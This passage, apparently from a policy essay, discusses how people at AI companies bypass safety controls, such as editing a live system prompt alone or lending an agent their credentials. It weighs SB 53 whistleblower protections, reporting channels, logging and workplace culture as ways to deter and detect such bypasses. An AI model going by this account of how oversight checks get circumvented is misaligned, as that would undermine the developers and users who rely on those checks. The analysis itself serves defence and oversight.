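California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects all employees who report a violation of SB 53 itself. It protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to a California State Assembly summary of amendments to the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late changes that narrowed eligibility.

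Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. According to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, the company must give monthly updates to the employee who made a report and must summarise reports every quarter for officers and directors who are not accused in them. These deadlines address the common belief that reporting changes nothing.

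It is less clear what an employee could win if her employer punished her anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says that covered employees can sue for damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages and predicts lawsuits over what relief is available. A worried engineer would have to decide whether to speak up without knowing which reading a court would adopt.

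For bypasses, the first tier probably matters more. If a company promises in its published plan that two people will approve any change to an unreleased model, an engineer who sees a colleague make one alone may be able to report it as a violation of SB 53, whatever her job is. Without that promise, she must be a covered employee and the danger must be catastrophic. An edit like either of xAI's would almost certainly not qualify.

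Legal protection is also not quite suited to this problem, because it shields employees from their employer. They need that if the company itself has decided to do something dangerous. But a company normally wants to hear about a lone engineer's bypass, and the witness is more likely to fear her teammates, or a manager who knew and said nothing.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Beri and Baker conclude that reporting programmes work better if they pay rewards, protect people from retaliation, accept anonymous reports, have enough staff and money, and advise people who are still deciding. All the cases involve people who spoke up, so the study is weaker evidence about why others stay silent.

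Reporting channels only help if somebody notices the bypass. Few colleagues would have been watching when somebody changed Grok's prompt in the middle of the night, and an engineer who lends an agent her credentials may leave no sign that a teammate would recognise. Companies therefore also need logs and alerts to help staff notice bypasses.

### What culture adds to technical controls

Culture mainly changes how many people attempt a bypass. In the earlier illustrative estimate, 20 attempts a year led to a 39 per cent chance of at least one harmful change in five years. If a better culture halved the attempts, that chance would fall to about 22 per cent. Better controls alone would reduce it further, to about 5 per cent, and both together would reduce it to about 2.5 per cent.

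Halving the attempts may be optimistic, because culture has little influence on people who mean harm or are certain they are right. Suppose such people make four of the 20 attempts and a better culture halves only the other 16. They would then make four of the remaining 12 attempts, a third instead of a fifth, so the average attempt would be more dangerous.

Culture can also shorten the time a bad change stays live, which an enforced check cannot do once the change has got past it. If an engineer realises at 3:30 a.m. that her edit to a prompt has gone wrong and wakes a colleague, users may see the bad prompt for less than an hour. If she expects to lose her job over it, she may try to fix it quietly or hope that nobody notices, and the prompt could stay live all day.

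Strict controls also have side effects if staff don't trust the people who run them. At the multinational with shadow security, even employees who wanted to protect its data worked around measures that slowed them down. If an AI company blocked every unapproved agent and punished anyone who complained, some engineers would probably move the work to personal laptops and accounts, which the company doesn't log. The evidence is mixed, since hidden research at Neptune seems to have fallen after the company tightened its procedures. Engineers also can't move everything to their own devices and accounts. A live system prompt exists only on the company's systems, so a check there would stop even an engineer who resents it. But an engineer can copy company data to her own laptop and run any agent she likes on it.
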